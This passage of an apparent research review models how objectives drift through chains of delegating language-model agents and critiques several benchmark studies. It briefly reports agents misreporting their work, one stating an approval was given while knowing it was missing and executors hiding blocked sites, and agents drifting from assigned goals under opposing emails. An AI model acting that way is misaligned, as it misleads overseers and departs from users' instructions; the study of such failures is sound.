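In a chain of mixed models, the anchor may therefore lie closer to the habits of the less pliable ones. But the analysis subtracted each topic's average position, which leaves mainly differences in style and manner of arguing. It doesn't show that a less pliable model would also shift the chain toward its own assumptions about a task. Twenty turns are also too few to show that the responses had stopped moving. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* describes similar convergence in loops between language and images, and likens it to what Bartlett saw in chains of people.

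### Adding access to the source

Now let each layer read the original request too, and give it a weight of u. With x* for the source, the recursion becomes

x_{k+1} = w·x_k + u·x* + (1−w−u)μ + ε_k.

In a settled chain the average threshold no longer changes from layer to layer, so it equals

(u·x* + (1−w−u)μ)/(1−w).

The source has a weight of u/(1−w) in this mixture, and the prior has the rest. For w = 0.6 and u = 0.3, each layer gives the prior a weight of only 0.1, but the chain settles on 75% source and 25% prior, which brings the threshold to $125.

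The prior's share grows from 10% at a single layer to 25% in the chain because the brief already contains the prior's influence on earlier layers. The prior acts as a bias of $10 per handoff, which becomes a permanent offset of $25 when the total pull is 0.4. The source is a fixed point of such a layer only if the user happens to want the usual thing.

| Weight on brief | Weight on source | Weight on prior | Average threshold, layer 3 | Average threshold, long run |
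|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | $149 | $200 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | $120 | $125 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | $159 | $175 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | $114 | $150 |

The weight w alone determines how quickly the chain settles and how widely its thresholds spread. The ratio of u to the prior's weight determines where it settles. The two chains with w = 0.6 therefore have the same half-life and spread but settle $50 apart. The chain with w = 0.9 is closest to the user's figure at the third layer, because its agents mostly copy their briefs, but it eventually settles halfway between that figure and the prior.

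An experimenter can measure the source's share by changing the source. If long chains are identical except that some start from a threshold of $100 and others from $300, a source share of 75% will leave the two groups $150 apart on average. Without access to the source, the two averages will converge. The experiment needs some starting requests that are far from the usual one, because otherwise a chain that returns to the prior will also end near the source.

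Research on human learning has a precedent for this mixture. In the original iterated-learning model, the structure of the world does not influence the languages that emerge. *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world* (Perfors and Navarro, 2011) showed that it does influence them if learners also draw conclusions about the language from the things they see. Under an approximation, the chain then settles on a distribution that depends on both the world and the prior, and the world matters more as each learner sees more of it.

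They tested this with chains of 20 people who learned invented words for squares. In one version the squares were clearly small or clearly large, and in the other they were dark or light. The final vocabularies followed these divisions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, agreement with the expected division was about 0.70 in both versions, and agreement with the other division was below 0.08. Each version had only two chains, but every participant saw the squares directly, much as every layer with source access sees the request.

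### Information that no later layer can restore

A more capable agent lower down cannot make up for a missing source. Let S be the user's request and B_k the brief that reaches layer k. Mutual information, written I(S; B_k), measures in bits how much the brief reduces uncertainty about the request. If each brief depends on the request only through the brief before it, the data processing inequality holds:

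I(S; B_{k+1}) ≤ I(S; B_k).

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) apply the inequality to messages between language-model agents. An agent that has the material behind a message could write the message itself, so it can work out anything that it could from the message alone. Replacing the material with the message therefore cannot improve the best achievable error rate.

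If the team lead would have written "Finish the vendor payment batch" whether or not the user had banned payments, the brief contains no information about the ban, and the worker cannot recover any by analyzing it. In the earlier chain with w = 0.8, if the thresholds users ask for follow the agents' prior distribution, the first layer's threshold has 0.74 bits of information about the request, the third layer's has 0.22 and the tenth's has 0.008. Seeing the tenth layer's threshold would reduce the standard deviation of even the best possible guess about the request by only 0.6%.

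The inequality is about lost information, but some errors distort a request without losing information. If every handoff adds exactly $5, a layer given that amount and its own depth can subtract the total. Error can also shrink without any gain in information. A cautious worker that always asks before paying does what this user wanted, but it would also ask a user who had already approved the payment.

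A chain can also recover the objective from independent knowledge related to the source. A company rule that all payments need approval could restore the ban even if nobody kept the request, because the user probably had the same rule in mind. The worker learns the rule from somewhere other than the briefs, so the inequality's assumption no longer holds.

An outside test can supply new information as well. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained each generation of language models on text from the previous one. They tracked compositionality, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. Without selection, it peaked at 0.47 around the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping a random 70% of the passages did not sustain it, but keeping the 70% that scored best on tests of comprehension and coherence did. Chains of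 training are only an analogy for delegation. The tests also favored text that communicated well, whether or not it preserved what the first generation had written.

Tran and Kiela point out that a well-chosen message may still help an agent more than the full material if the agent uses long contexts poorly. In their experiments on multi-step reasoning questions, single agents matched or beat teams with the same reasoning budget, except at the smallest budget. This result is consistent with the inequality, but the experiments didn't measure how much information the messages lost.

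### Checking against the brief or against the source

Many checks in a delegation chain compare a layer's work with the brief that layer received. Such a check can catch a new slip but does not correct inherited error, so the error still follows a random walk with a smaller σ. If local checks halve the slips from σ = 1 to σ = 0.5, the spread after 100 layers is 5. With σ = 1 and no local checks, correction toward the source at κ = 0.2 keeps the spread at 1.67.

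| Layers | Spread, local checks halve σ | Spread, source correction at κ = 0.2 | Spread, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 1.43 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 1.66 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 2.74 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 1.67 | 0.83 |

The local checks give the smaller spread in chains of up to eleven layers. Most delegation chains are shorter than that, so good local checks may be more useful in practice than weak re-anchoring, even though the checks do not bound the error. They would have to remove five-sixths of every slip to match source correction at 100 layers.

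Local checks also reduce bias, but the remaining bias accumulates. If they halve a bias of 0.3, the average error after 100 layers is 15, compared with 1.5 under source correction. For the payment ban, halving the loss per handoff from 3% to 1.5% raises the share of chains that still have the ban from 74% to 86% after ten handoffs, and from 5% to 22% after 100. With more handoffs, the share keeps falling toward zero.

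If agents also rely on a prior, checking against the brief raises w. The chain then moves toward the usual task more slowly, but it still ends there.

### When the user changes the request

The source has stayed fixed so far, but users change their minds while work is under way. Delegation error then has to be measured from the current request. If the user lowers the threshold by v dollars during each handoff, the effect is the same as a handoff bias of v, and the chain ends up lagging behind the target by v/κ, the target's speed divided by the correction strength. At κ = 0.2, a target that falls by $5 per layer leaves the chain $25 too high. The chain can catch up after a single change. If the user lowers the threshold once, from $100 to $60, the $40 gap shrinks to about $20 after three layers at the same κ.

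This assumes that each layer reads the latest version. If the layers go back to the first message, they return to $100, because a superseded request acts like a misreading that every layer shares. If a quarter of the layers' readings come from the old version and the rest from the new one, the average threshold settles at $70. A superseded limit can cause the same problem. Once the user has approved the payments, a worker that restores the original ban blocks work the user now wants done.

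Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, measured how well agents handle such changes. Their benchmark, IntentFlux, turns tasks with checkable answers into dialogues in which a simulated user replaces some requirements and withdraws others. Eight models completely solved between 58% and 64% of 125 tasks when they received the final request directly, but only between 18% and 26% when they had to work it out from the dialogues with the most changes.

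Conversation length alone explains little of this drop. In a control with the same number of turns but no changes, the average score was 0.734, close to the 0.778 for a single message. The matching dialogues with changes scored 0.469. On one set of tool-use tasks, however, scores rose as the number of changes increased.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to fix this with StateForge, a program that updates a list of current requirements after every message. With one model, it raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. Supplying the true final list raised the score to 0.549, still well below the 0.778 the model scored when given the request on its own. The old messages remained in view in both cases, so even an exact statement of the current request did not fully cancel their influence. Ordinary methods for condensing the conversation scored 0.354 and 0.392. A condensed history can contain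 both an old value and its replacement. The advantage of an explicit list is less certain, because simple recaps with the same computing budget did not differ significantly from StateForge.

These tests used single agents in conversation with a simulated user, so the scores don't measure drift along a chain, but they are relevant to what a chain should pass down. The models often failed to work out the current request even though the full transcript contained everything they needed. In a further test with live tools, partial scores were 0.103 lower after a changing dialogue than after a direct request, and the gap disappeared when the user restated the whole request at the end.

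## Have bounded errors been measured in chains of language models?

Experiments on language models have found errors that stay level, keep growing or shrink from one agent to the next. None of the experiments below shows that re-anchoring bounds delegation error. Some used chains that were too short, and some measured damaged documents or false statements instead of changed objectives. The experiments in which every agent could see the original request had no comparison group without it.

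### The case for an equilibrium

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, make the most direct claim that drift is bounded. They studied single models in long conversations, not handoffs between agents. At each turn, they compared the tested model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which saw the user's original goal and the same conversation.

Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next word. With q for the tested model's probabilities and p for the reference model's, it is

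D = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)),

summed over all words y. It is zero if the models agree completely and has no upper limit. If only two words are possible, and the tested model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the reference gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.37.

Dongre and colleagues describe its course with the recurrence

D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t.

Here g is the systematic change from one turn to the next, η_t is bounded noise and δ_t is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. If g lowers high values and raises low ones, the divergence fluctuates around an equilibrium, D*.

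One of their two tests was an eight-turn rewriting task. At every turn, a model had to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal tone and in 100 to 200 words, while the user made conflicting requests, such as to add a personal anecdote. In a published example with a limit of 130 words, the small model LLaMA 3.1 8B wrote 118 words at the first turn, 170 at the second and 160 at the third. A reminder at the fourth turn brought the count down to 125.

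The other test used τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations about shopping and flights. Language models played the customers, each with a fixed goal. Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 7.5% for LLaMA 3.1 8B, 6.5% for Qwen 2 7B and 11.8% for LLaMA 3.1 70B. They also raised a judge model's ratings of how well the customers kept to their goals and profiles, from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4. Without reminders, the divergence stayed within a narrow band from early to late turns.

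### What the fitted slopes imply

To look for a pull toward equilibrium, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the changes between turns:

D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b·D_t + noise.

A negative slope b means that high values of D_t tend to fall, and −a/b estimates the equilibrium. All the fitted slopes were negative. Adding D_t to both sides gives the autoregressive model, in which a fraction 1+b of any deviation from equilibrium remains after one turn, so −b corresponds to the correction strength κ.

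| Model | Condition | Slope b | Share left, 1+b | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no reminders | −0.96 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | reminders | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | no reminders | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | reminders | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | no reminders | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | reminders | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

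A gradual return with κ = 0.2 would give a slope of −0.2 and leave 0.8 of a deviation after one turn. In four of the six fits, the fraction left is between −0.25 and 0.04, so a high divergence at one turn helps little in predicting the divergence at the next. Independent noise around a fixed level and a full correction at every turn would both produce this pattern, and the regression can't distinguish them.

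With reminders, LLaMA 3.1 8B has a coefficient of −1.44, which makes its equilibrium unstable in Dongre and colleagues' model. A deviation of 1 would become −1.44, then about 2.1, and would reach a size of about 13 after seven turns. A monotone g that falls too steeply overshoots by more each turn, so the conditions they state for convergence, a monotone g and bounded noise, are not sufficient. The reminders themselves may also have produced the steep slope, because the regression has no separate term for the turns at which they occurred and so treats a drop after a reminder as part of the language model's own dynamics.

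Dongre and colleagues report that the equilibria consistently shift downward with reminders, but the estimate for LLaMA 3.1 70B rises from 14.8 to 15.7. They also report a rank correlation below −0.7 between the divergence and its next change, although two of the six values in their table are −0.32 and −0.54.

The GPT-4.1 rows compare the reference model with itself, so there should be almost nothing to correct. Yet the slope without reminders is −0.96, close to the slopes for LLaMA 3.1 70B. A slope like this in another model is therefore weak evidence of a pull.

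The paper's formal bound has a separate problem. It reads

|D_t − D*| ≤ λ^t |D_0 − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1−λ),

where λ is between 0 and 1, ε is the largest possible noise and δ̄ is the average strength of the correction. With λ = 0.8, ε = 1 and δ̄ = 2, the last term is −5. As the first term fades, the bound would require a distance to be negative. This happens whenever δ̄ exceeds ε, which is also the condition Dongre and colleagues give for reminders to lower the equilibrium.

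In a linear version of the model, a correction of δ at every turn lowers the equilibrium by δ/(1−λ), whether or not δ exceeds the noise. It does not change the amount of noise around the equilibrium. Two isolated reminders would have only a temporary effect, unless their text in the conversation had a lasting influence.

### Negative slopes without a pull

Each line was probably fitted to seven points from the rewriting task. An eight-turn conversation has seven changes, and the reported rank correlations are all multiples of 1/28, as they must be for seven pairs of values without ties. The larger equilibria, between 15 and 20, also match the rewriting task and not τ-bench, where the average divergences were between 5.8 and 6.9.

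A negative slope fitted to only seven points is weak evidence that something pulls the divergence back. Suppose the divergence has no such pull and moves up or down by 1 at each turn with equal probability. Over eight turns, it can follow 128 equally likely paths. Fitting the same line to each path gives an average slope of −0.57. The slope is negative for 118 paths and −1 or steeper for 30.

The bias arises because the regression compares each value with the average of the same short series. A series that starts on one side of its own average must later cross to the other side, which looks like a return to the middle. The bias shrinks as the series gets longer, to about −0.05 for 100 changes. In 1979, the statisticians David Dickey and Wayne Fuller worked out how steep a slope has to be before it counts as evidence against a random walk.

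Dongre and colleagues resampled the conversations as a check, and the slopes stayed negative. Resampling measures how much the estimate varies across sets of conversations. It doesn't remove the bias, because every resampled conversation is as short as the original.

Measurement error also produces negative slopes. Suppose the true divergence never changes, but each reading has an independent error. A reading that is 2 too high is followed, on average, by a drop of 2, which gives a slope of −1 however long the series is.

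The divergence curves were noisy and roughly level, which is evidence against rapid growth within eight turns. But the tested model had access to the original goal throughout. In the rewriting task, its instructions described the constraints as mandatory and required it to check every one before each answer. The simulated customers also kept their goals. Dongre and colleagues did not test a model without the goal, so their results may not apply to a worker that receives only a shortened brief.

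The reference model also received the conflicting requests. If both models had complied and added a personal anecdote, both would have broken the user's constraints, but the divergence between them would have stayed low. The divergence level also includes ordinary differences between models, since LLaMA and GPT-4.1 would choose different words even if both followed the goal perfectly.

### Damage that keeps accumulating

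Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, found errors that kept growing. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents and editing tasks from 52 professional domains. Each task comes with its reverse, so a perfect model would recover the original document. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one ledger in date order. Each edit runs in a new session that works on the previous session's output, so later sessions don't have the original document.

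After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, the three best models had damaged 25% of the content on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9 out of 100, Claude 4.6 Opus 73.1 and GPT 5.4 71.5. The average loss over all 19 models was 50%.

Laban and colleagues extended some of the runs to 100 edits. The table also shows how GPT 5.4 would have scored if it had kept losing content at the average rate of its first ten edits.

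| Edits | GPT 5.4 | GPT 5.4 at a constant rate | GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 58.4 |
| 20 | 72.9 | 63.5 | 49.3 |
| 50 | 66.2 | 32.2 | 39.3 |
| 100 | 58.7 | 10.3 | 33.3 |

The loss slowed a great deal but didn't stop. GPT 5.4 lost 7.5 points over the last 50 edits, and Laban and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau in any model.

Loss can slow down without any repair because some documents are more fragile than others. Suppose half of them lose nothing and the other half lose 5% of their remaining content at every edit. The average loss is then 20% after ten edits, 32% after twenty and just under 50% after a hundred. The curve levels off because the fragile half has little left to lose. In DELEGATE-52, 17 of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly, while many other kinds of document suffered heavy damage. Laban and colleagues also repeated the same few edits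 in the longer runs, so earlier edits might already have destroyed the content that later ones would have damaged.

Laban and colleagues found that about 80% of all damage came from critical failures, which they defined as losses of at least 10 points in one round trip. Error models with small, normally distributed slips fit this pattern poorly. GPT 5.4 had at least one critical failure in 13.9% of runs by the first round trip and in 55.2% by the tenth. If the risk per round trip had stayed constant, the figure would have reached 78% by the tenth, so the risk fell over time, like the declining failure rates that Ord describes for single agents.

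Early scores also predicted later ones poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had nearly the same score after two edits, 91.5 and 91.1, but scored 48.3 and 64.1 after twenty. Each additional 1,000 tokens of document length (roughly 750 words) lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 after twenty.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* later reported a loss of 19–34% for strong models over 20 edits, and less than 1% for Python. Microsoft called the benchmark a stress test with limited human checking between steps and said it did not measure whether users got their tasks done. Working products can reduce this loss with verification loops and specialized tools. The basic tools that Laban and colleagues tried did not help. GPT 5.4 scored 68.3 with them and 71.5 without.

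Damage to a document is different from a change in objective. An agent that copies a $1,840 invoice into the ledger as $1,480 has damaged the ledger but may still be trying to do exactly what the user asked. An agent can also keep a perfect ledger while issuing payments the user has forbidden. In DELEGATE-52, every session received a correct instruction directly from the benchmark, so the instructions contained no delegation error.

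The result is more relevant where agents store the objective itself in a document that each agent edits, such as a plan or list of requirements. That document could lose a requirement the same way the ledger loses an entry.

### Drift across handoffs

The test of semantic drift in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* is closer to delegation. An engineer agent wrote a technical report, which went to an advertising designer agent and then to a product manager agent. Each agent saw only its predecessor's output.

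A judge model found medium to high drift in the final advertising copy, which shows that meaning can change substantially in a short chain. But good advertising copy leaves out details from a technical report that customers don't need, and a judge may count some of these omissions as drift. The study also compares only the two ends of the chain, so it doesn't show whether the meaning changed gradually or at one handoff.

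*EAIR* measures each handoff separately. A judge model rated eight handoffs on five kinds of change and had to support each verdict with an exact quotation. In one recorded case, the third and fourth handoffs still included the need for approval. Then an agent merged several results and wrote that approval had been given, although it had earlier recognized that approval was missing. The average drift per handoff would not have predicted this error, because the requirement was intact until the last step, when the agent reported it as met.

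The study also tested ways to reduce such errors, with 30 runs in each condition. Originally, agents sent a final message in 21 runs, and nine of those messages (43%) contained drift. Removing time pressure reduced the number with drift to five, as did a weak rule for merging results. However, agents sent only 13 messages without time pressure, so the share with drift was still 38%. With the merging rule, they still sent 21, and the share fell to 24%.

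### Chains in which every agent sees the original prompt

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested chains in which every agent received the original prompt and all earlier answers. The researchers ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. They divided each answer into individual claims and scored the claims' lack of factual support from 0 to 1.

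In the three-agent chains, this hallucination score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the third, but factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues traced individual claims and found that 35% of transitions were corrections, 19% made a claim less wrong, 7% made it worse, and 15% were deletions or overcorrections. Deleting a doubtful claim lowers the hallucination score, but the answer may lose something the user needed.

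The drop is hard to interpret because part of it may reflect the change of model. GPT-5.3 seems to have always gone first and LLaMA-3-70B always third, because their average scores match those positions exactly. GPT-5.3's average over the whole study equals the average of the first agents' scores in the two sets of chains, and LLaMA-3-70B's equals the third agents' score.

A separate comparison of six model orders suggests that position matters too. GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 or 0.338 when it was third in the chain, compared with 0.422 when it was first. The difference of about 0.09 is more than half of the original drop of 0.15. But the third agent has two earlier answers to work from, and it may improve by comparing them rather than by going back to the prompt. Separating the two effects would require chains in which later agents don't see the prompt.

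Jamshidi and colleagues describe the hallucination score h with an autoregressive model:

h_i = α·h_{i−1} + β·H(p) + noise,

where H(p) is the uncertainty that comes from the prompt itself. If α is between −1 and 1, the average score settles at βH(p)/(1−α), which has the same form as the offset b/κ. But they list estimating coefficients of this kind as future work, so their results don't establish that α lies in this range. A three-agent chain has only two transitions, and each ended with a different model.

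Unsupported claims also differ from delegation error, since an answer can be true but ignore the user's request. Semantic drift from the prompt, which the study also measured, is closer. Drift was 0.523 at the end of two-agent chains and 0.257 at the end of three-agent chains, but the last agent was again a different model in each, DeepSeek-V3 in the shorter chains and LLaMA-3-70B in the longer ones.

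### Measuring how much of an injected error survives

Researchers can estimate correction more directly by injecting an error and tracking it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called REPA in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They run the same task twice, once normally and once with an injected error, and a judge model scores the difference between the two runs at every agent. The scores cover factual errors, hallucinations, faithfulness to sources and relevance to the task, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

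REPA fits two matrices for each agent. Matrix A describes how differences in earlier messages change the agent's input, and matrix M describes how a difference in the input changes the output. Their product, MA, estimates how much of an earlier agent's error reaches this agent's output. For a single kind of error in a simple chain, MA corresponds to a(1−κ), the factor by which an inherited error changes at each layer. REPA predicts the difference in the final answer by multiplying these effects along every path through the system.

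Yu and colleagues tested the method with three Qwen models and six ways of organizing agents, including a simple sequence. Predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for the best method that ignored intermediate steps. Local measurements can therefore help predict which arrangements pass on the most error.

The predicted sizes are less reliable than the predicted rankings. The average absolute error of the predictions was 0.22 to 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.25 to 0.26 of the same comparison method. On questions about photosynthesis, the rank correlation was 0.82 but the average error was 0.39. For a bound, the size matters more than the ranking. A $40 error shrinks to about $9 after 30 layers if each layer passes on 95% of it, but grows to about $173 if each layer passes on 105%.

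REPA also doesn't address long chains. It adds up the paths in a system with a fixed number of steps, so it needs no assumption that errors eventually fade. Yu and colleagues don't publish the fitted factor for each agent, which would show whether errors shrink or grow at a typical handoff. The fitted entries cannot be negative, so the method can't represent a correction that overshoots. Because it tracks only the difference between two runs, it doesn't estimate the noise or bias that every handoff adds.

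An error in the input that all agents shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while an error that reached only one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. When only one agent is misled, the others can still work from correct material and may outweigh or correct the mistake. But the shared error also reached more agents directly, so the comparison doesn't show how much an undamaged source helps by itself.

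### Scores with a ceiling level off anyway

Most of these studies use scores with a fixed range. A hallucination score cannot exceed 1, and a document cannot lose more than all its content. A rising average score must therefore level off eventually, even if the underlying error grows without limit.

The table uses the $100 threshold and a judge who scores the error from 0 to 100 in proportion to its size, with 100 for any error of $50 or more. It compares a random walk with a chain that corrects toward the source at κ = 0.05. In both, slips have a standard deviation of $10 and no bias.

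| Handoffs | Spread, no correction | Average score, no correction | Spread, κ = 0.05 | Average score, κ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $17 | 28 | $16 | 26 |
| 10 | $32 | 47 | $26 | 40 |
| 30 | $55 | 66 | $31 | 47 |
| 100 | $100 | 80 | $32 | 48 |

Without correction, the score rises by almost 3 points per handoff between the 3rd and 10th handoffs, but by only 0.2 points per handoff between the 30th and 100th. The spread nearly doubles over that later stretch, but a researcher could easily mistake the slower rise for an equilibrium.

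The ceiling can also hide growth in injected errors. If an agent turns a $60 error into an $80 error, the score is 100 before and after, so the error appears unchanged although it has grown by a third. Injecting small errors avoids this problem, but the judge's noise then matters more.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better test would use a quantity without a ceiling, such as the payment threshold, and let agents write the briefs themselves. In half of the chains, the researchers would add $40 to the threshold in the first brief. They would also vary whether later layers can read the user's request. The main explanations then predict different results:

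| What layers do | The added $40 | Spread in the other chains | Effect of removing access to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the brief with random slips | stays | keeps growing | none |
| Correct toward the request | fades | settles | the $40 stays and the spread keeps growing |
| Move toward the usual task | fades | settles | none |
| Magnify inherited errors | grows | grows faster and faster | none |
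| Copy perfectly, but the judge is noisy | stays | level from the start | none |

The difference between chains with and without the added error measures how much of the error remains. Any bias or pull toward the usual task affects both groups equally, so it cancels in the linear model. The comparison also avoids the bias of short regressions, because the researchers know the size of the added error instead of estimating it from a noisy series.

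After five more handoffs, the average difference would still be $40 without correction, but about $31 at κ = 0.05 and $13 at κ = 0.2. With slips of $10 and 100 chains in each group, the standard error of the difference is less than $4, so the stronger correction would be obvious and the weaker one only just detectable.

Detecting correction from the spread of errors across chains requires longer chains. To distinguish κ = 0.05 from no correction by two standard errors, researchers would need about 1,600 chains per group at three handoffs, about 90 at ten and about 13 at thirty. These numbers assume normally distributed slips. If rare, large failures cause most of the damage, as in DELEGATE-52, researchers would need many more chains.

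The researchers should also report how much each layer corrects the error, not only the average correction. If some layers correct the error fully and others magnify it, the average error can shrink while its variance grows without limit. Repeated ratings of the same brief would show how much of the measured spread comes from the judge.

For a yes-or-no limit, such as the ban on issuing payments, researchers could delete it from a brief and count how often later layers restore it. They would also need to run chains for users who never imposed a ban. If agents add one just as often in those chains, they are following a habit rather than the request.

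Sun and colleagues used part of this design for single handoffs. They confirmed that an agent recognized a restriction when it had the full context, then varied the handoff while keeping the permissions fixed, and finally repaired the brief to see whether the restriction took effect again. They found that authorization checks sharply reduced forbidden actions, although the briefs remained just as degraded. An experiment that recorded only the actions would have missed the loss of the restriction from the brief, and the next agent in a longer chain would have inherited that loss.

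## Does access to the original request supply the correction?

Designers can give the layers of a chain access to the user's request in several ways. An agent can copy the request into every brief it writes, or the brief can point to a single stored original, such as a file. The software that runs the agents can repeat the request to each of them as a reminder. A program outside the chain can also keep a record of the request and check each consequential action, such as a payment or an email to a vendor, against it.

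These methods should act on different terms of the model:

| Method | Correction strength κ | Noise σ and bias b | Reading error τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy in each brief | falls with depth if copies degrade | lower while the copy is good | grows as copies degrade |
| Reference to a stored original | depends on how many layers open it | unchanged | same at every depth |
| Reminder | higher if more layers check | unchanged | unchanged |
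| Outside check of each action | near 1 for the actions it covers | unchanged in the briefs | one reading, shared by all layers |

Copying the request protects against error less well as the chain gets longer. Suppose, as before, that each handoff drops the payment ban with a probability of 3%, and that a layer that can see the request restores a missing ban 20% of the time. With a permanent original, the share of briefs without the ban levels off at 13%. If agents instead retype the request at each handoff, with a 3% chance of losing it each time, the share without the ban is 7% after three handoffs and 14% after ten, almost the same as with a permanent original. But it reaches 32% after thirty handoffs and 83% after a hundred. As copies are lost, the average κ falls toward zero and the bound no longer holds.

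A program that copies the text mechanically avoids this problem. Reminders also work best if a program takes them from a stored original, though reminders lowered divergence by at most 12% in the tests by Dongre and colleagues.

### Copies and references in long chains

*Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared retyping information with passing it by reference in chains of dozens of agents. When an agent in the paper's framework, JAZ, has nearly filled its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), it hands the rest of the job to a new agent. JAZ keeps the user's prompt and the agent's whole history as variables in a programming environment, so the agent can pass them on by name. Agents in the comparison version could delegate in the same way but had no such variables, so they had to write out whatever they passed on.

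Both versions used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, on a benchmark of 1,284 consecutive tasks from a simulated university semester. Of these, 207 required information from more than 50 tasks earlier. Agents that could pass references solved 70% of the 207, compared with 32% for agents that had to retype and 25% for agents that started every task with no memory, so retyping preserved little of what those tasks needed.

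One exam question shows the effect of losing the original instructions. It asked about a fictional protocol from a lecture 497 tasks earlier. In one run with references, the agent that reached the question after 69 delegations searched the full history, found the lecture and answered correctly. In the retyping version, the user's prompt had warned that exam questions concerned fictional protocols and had explained how to keep a history, but both instructions were lost after dozens of delegations. The agent therefore did not search for the lecture and answered incorrectly from its knowledge of the real world.

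This is one question, which Li and colleagues picked for analysis because the reference version solved it in all three runs and the retyping version in none. A single history that survives 69 handoffs is also compatible with a loss rate of up to about 4% per handoff, at the 95% confidence level. The difference in scores can't be credited to the prompt alone, because the reference version also preserved every lecture word for word. Each agent also had to include the reference when it delegated, and JAZ sent a warning with a code template whenever the context window was filling up, so the successful version combined a reference with a reminder.

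### Details that managers add

A brief can also go wrong because the manager adds something to it. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten et al., 2026) tested four models on simple factual questions, such as the release years of five titles. In one arrangement, a single agent searched the web itself. In the others, an orchestrator (the manager) wrote a question for each item and sent it to an executor, a second copy of the same model that could search the web but never saw the user's question.

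For facts from before the models' training data ended, a single agent and orchestrators that had to delegate every item were both right 77% of the time. For newer facts, the single agent scored 75%, but delegation lowered accuracy to 66% when it was required and 64% when it was optional.

One reason was that orchestrators filled in details from memory. All the titles were books, but the users' questions did not say so, and GPT-5 often specified what kind of work each title was. When it had to delegate, these additions were correct 93% of the time for older books and 6% of the time for new ones. For example, it turned a question about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, into one about a song of the same name, and the executor correctly reported that the song came out in 2015. GPT-5 also turned a question about *The Calamity Club*, another 2026 novel, into one about a film. The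 right book appeared three times in the executor's search results, but the executor still answered 1913, and the orchestrator accepted the answer.

In the model, these additions pull toward the prior and do the most harm when the request is unfamiliar. The answer about the song would have passed a check against the brief, because the executor followed the brief exactly.

The original question did not identify the titles as books, so an executor that saw it would still have had to interpret it. But the question listed five titles together, and the other four might have made the right reading obvious. Stojanovska and colleagues did not test this. Their single agents also guessed wrong at times, but recovered more easily because they could see their own guess next to the search results. When a website blocked access, single agents answered 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 52%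 to 54% under delegation, where the executor often did not report the block.

Qwen3-30B, a small open-weight model, did better with forced delegation in six of eight conditions. But GPT-5 had the largest drop, from 89% to 35% on economic growth figures for 2025.

### Agents that have their instructions and follow something else

An agent with access to the original objective may still not return to it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues showed this for single agents in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). Their agents managed a simulated stock portfolio with instructions either to maximize profit or to minimize carbon emissions, while receiving emails and news articles that favored the opposite goal. All four models drifted to some degree, although the best one kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

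*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation to test what happens when one agent takes over from another. The researchers scored drift from 0, when the whole budget was in stocks that fit the assigned goal, to 1, when it was all in the opposite kind. Newer models showed practically no drift over 30 steps when they worked from the start. The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, drift for 30 steps. Each newer model continued from GPT-4o-mini's history for ten more steps, with the original goal still in its own instructions.

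Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had resisted drift when acting alone, but they continued GPT-4o-mini's drift after taking over from it. Versions that reason before acting did better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. In a harder test, GPT-4o-mini pursued a temporary goal for 32 steps and should then have switched back. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps of taking over. Most of the other models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but they did not sell the stocks they had inherited, so the old error remained.

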